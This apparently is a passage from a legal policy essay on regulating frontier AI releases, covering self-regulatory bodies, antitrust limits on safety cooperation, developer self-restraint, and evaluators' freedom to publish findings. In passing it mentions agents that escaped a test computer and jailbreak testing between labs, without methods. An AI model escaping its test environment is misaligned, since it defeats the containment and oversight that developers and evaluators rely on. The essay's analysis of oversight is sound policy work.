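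That solution works only if the supervisor can judge the recommendation. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards. If he is right, officials might sign whatever the industry body sent them. A court might accept that arrangement as long as officials had the legal power to refuse, but it would do little to protect the public.

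Too much government control could cause a different legal problem. In 2015 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government even though Congress had declared it a private company, largely because the government had so much control over its board and operations. If courts treated an AI body the same way, its governors might lose their protection from presidential removal, which Thomas considers one of the body's main advantages.

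### Safety cooperation and antitrust

The three companies' planned standards authority would avoid the nondelegation problem because it would have no government power. But it would be more exposed to antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. FINRA's members can agree on common standards because Congress authorized the system and the SEC supervises it.

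Antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's warning about a competitive moat also applies to exemptions. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern.

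Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could probably warn Anthropic about a new jailbreak or a way that agents had escaped a test computer. The statement is less helpful for agreements about release dates, capabilities or the pace of development.

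Hassabis said his proposed body could lead a coordinated slowdown. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman have argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. If competitors agreed privately to hold back better products, a safety motive might not protect them from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids led to unsafe buildings.

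Companies can also use safety standards to shut out a particular rival. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. The proposal to allow it failed by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that the leading steel producer was not immune from antitrust liability for this, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the code. Developers of hosted models could try something similar by voting for a standard that no open-weight model could meet. There might also be a good safety reason for such a standard, and a court would find it hard to separate that motive from the desire to exclude competitors.

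As a temporary solution, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, who would then be exempt from antitrust liability for work done under the agreement. A mandatory government limit would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another.

### A developer's control over its own model

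All of these plans would still let a developer withhold its own model. The developer usually sees the test results first and can act without waiting for anyone, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A regulator with a 30-day deadline might have taken longer to reach the same decision.

But a company can decide not to use this power. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over competitors. Thomas quotes the company as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and he concludes that competition left it no choice.

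That conclusion goes too far. Competition makes a pause expensive, but a rich company can sometimes afford one. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic chose to wait even though it had begun trading on the stock market less than two weeks earlier and had new shareholders to worry about.

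The November delay also shows the limits of self-restraint. Anthropic alone will decide in January whether its security is good enough to continue. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, but they cannot stop a release themselves. Holding back a model doesn't make it safe for internal use, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

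Amodei accepts that self-restraint is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his proposals include government authority to block models that independent testers find unsafe. A developer should keep the power to withhold its own model, but that does not justify letting it overrule others who refuse to approve a release.

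### Control over evaluators' reports

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Yet as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

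The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Some contracts already stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether the redactions were major.

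The dispute over OpenAI's Hugging Face report shows that changes in emphasis can matter as well as redactions. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters story, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed nonpublic information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same, but a change of emphasis can make a serious finding look minor even if none of it is deleted. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

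On October 15 Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

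Other evaluators have weaker rights. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If the evaluator in the hypothetical case had a similar contract, the developer could keep the virus finding from the public. If no law required the finding to be reported, the responsible agency might not hear of it either.

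A company has a good claim to protect its trade secrets, but a much weaker one to approve conclusions about its own product. METR's terms come close to reflecting this difference. They would be stronger if a neutral person settled disputes over redactions, because METR can complain about redactions but cannot reverse them. Anthropic wrote the terms and chose the evaluator, so a less cooperative developer could offer much less.

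The planned standards authority, which intends to certify auditors, could create another conflict of interest. Its reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, though the organizers had not yet approached everyone on their list. If Barnes took the post while still leading METR, she could help set the standards that her own organization had to meet.

### Rivals' models and the rules themselves

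None of these plans would let one company veto a rival's release. Thomas's design comes closest by giving the industry governors a collective vote, which the supervisor could override.

Giving each company a veto would be very hard to justify. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a rival's new model to take 5 percent of its sales. Blocking that model would protect about $83 million in revenue each month. The developer could object in bad faith, or withdraw its objection in return for the rival's promise not to block the developer's next model. Frontier developers might then approve one another's models while a newcomer with nothing to trade went without approval. Carter Coal also suggests that a law creating such a veto would be unconstitutional.

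Anthropic and OpenAI have already contributed their expertise without a veto. In 2025 they tested each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found concerning behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well on some jailbreak tests. Because the models were already on sale, neither company could delay the other's release by exaggerating a problem. A regulator could also use such tests before a release, as long as its own staff reproduced any result that counted against the model.

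Companies already have some informal power over the rules. If Zuckerberg's and Huang's opposition did stall the draft order, they helped block a regulator that would have affected their own businesses, although the president could have signed the order anyway. Asking Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree before the government acts could also let any one of them delay federal rules by not agreeing. Thomas's deadline would remove much of that power, because the supervisor would write the rule if the companies failed to.
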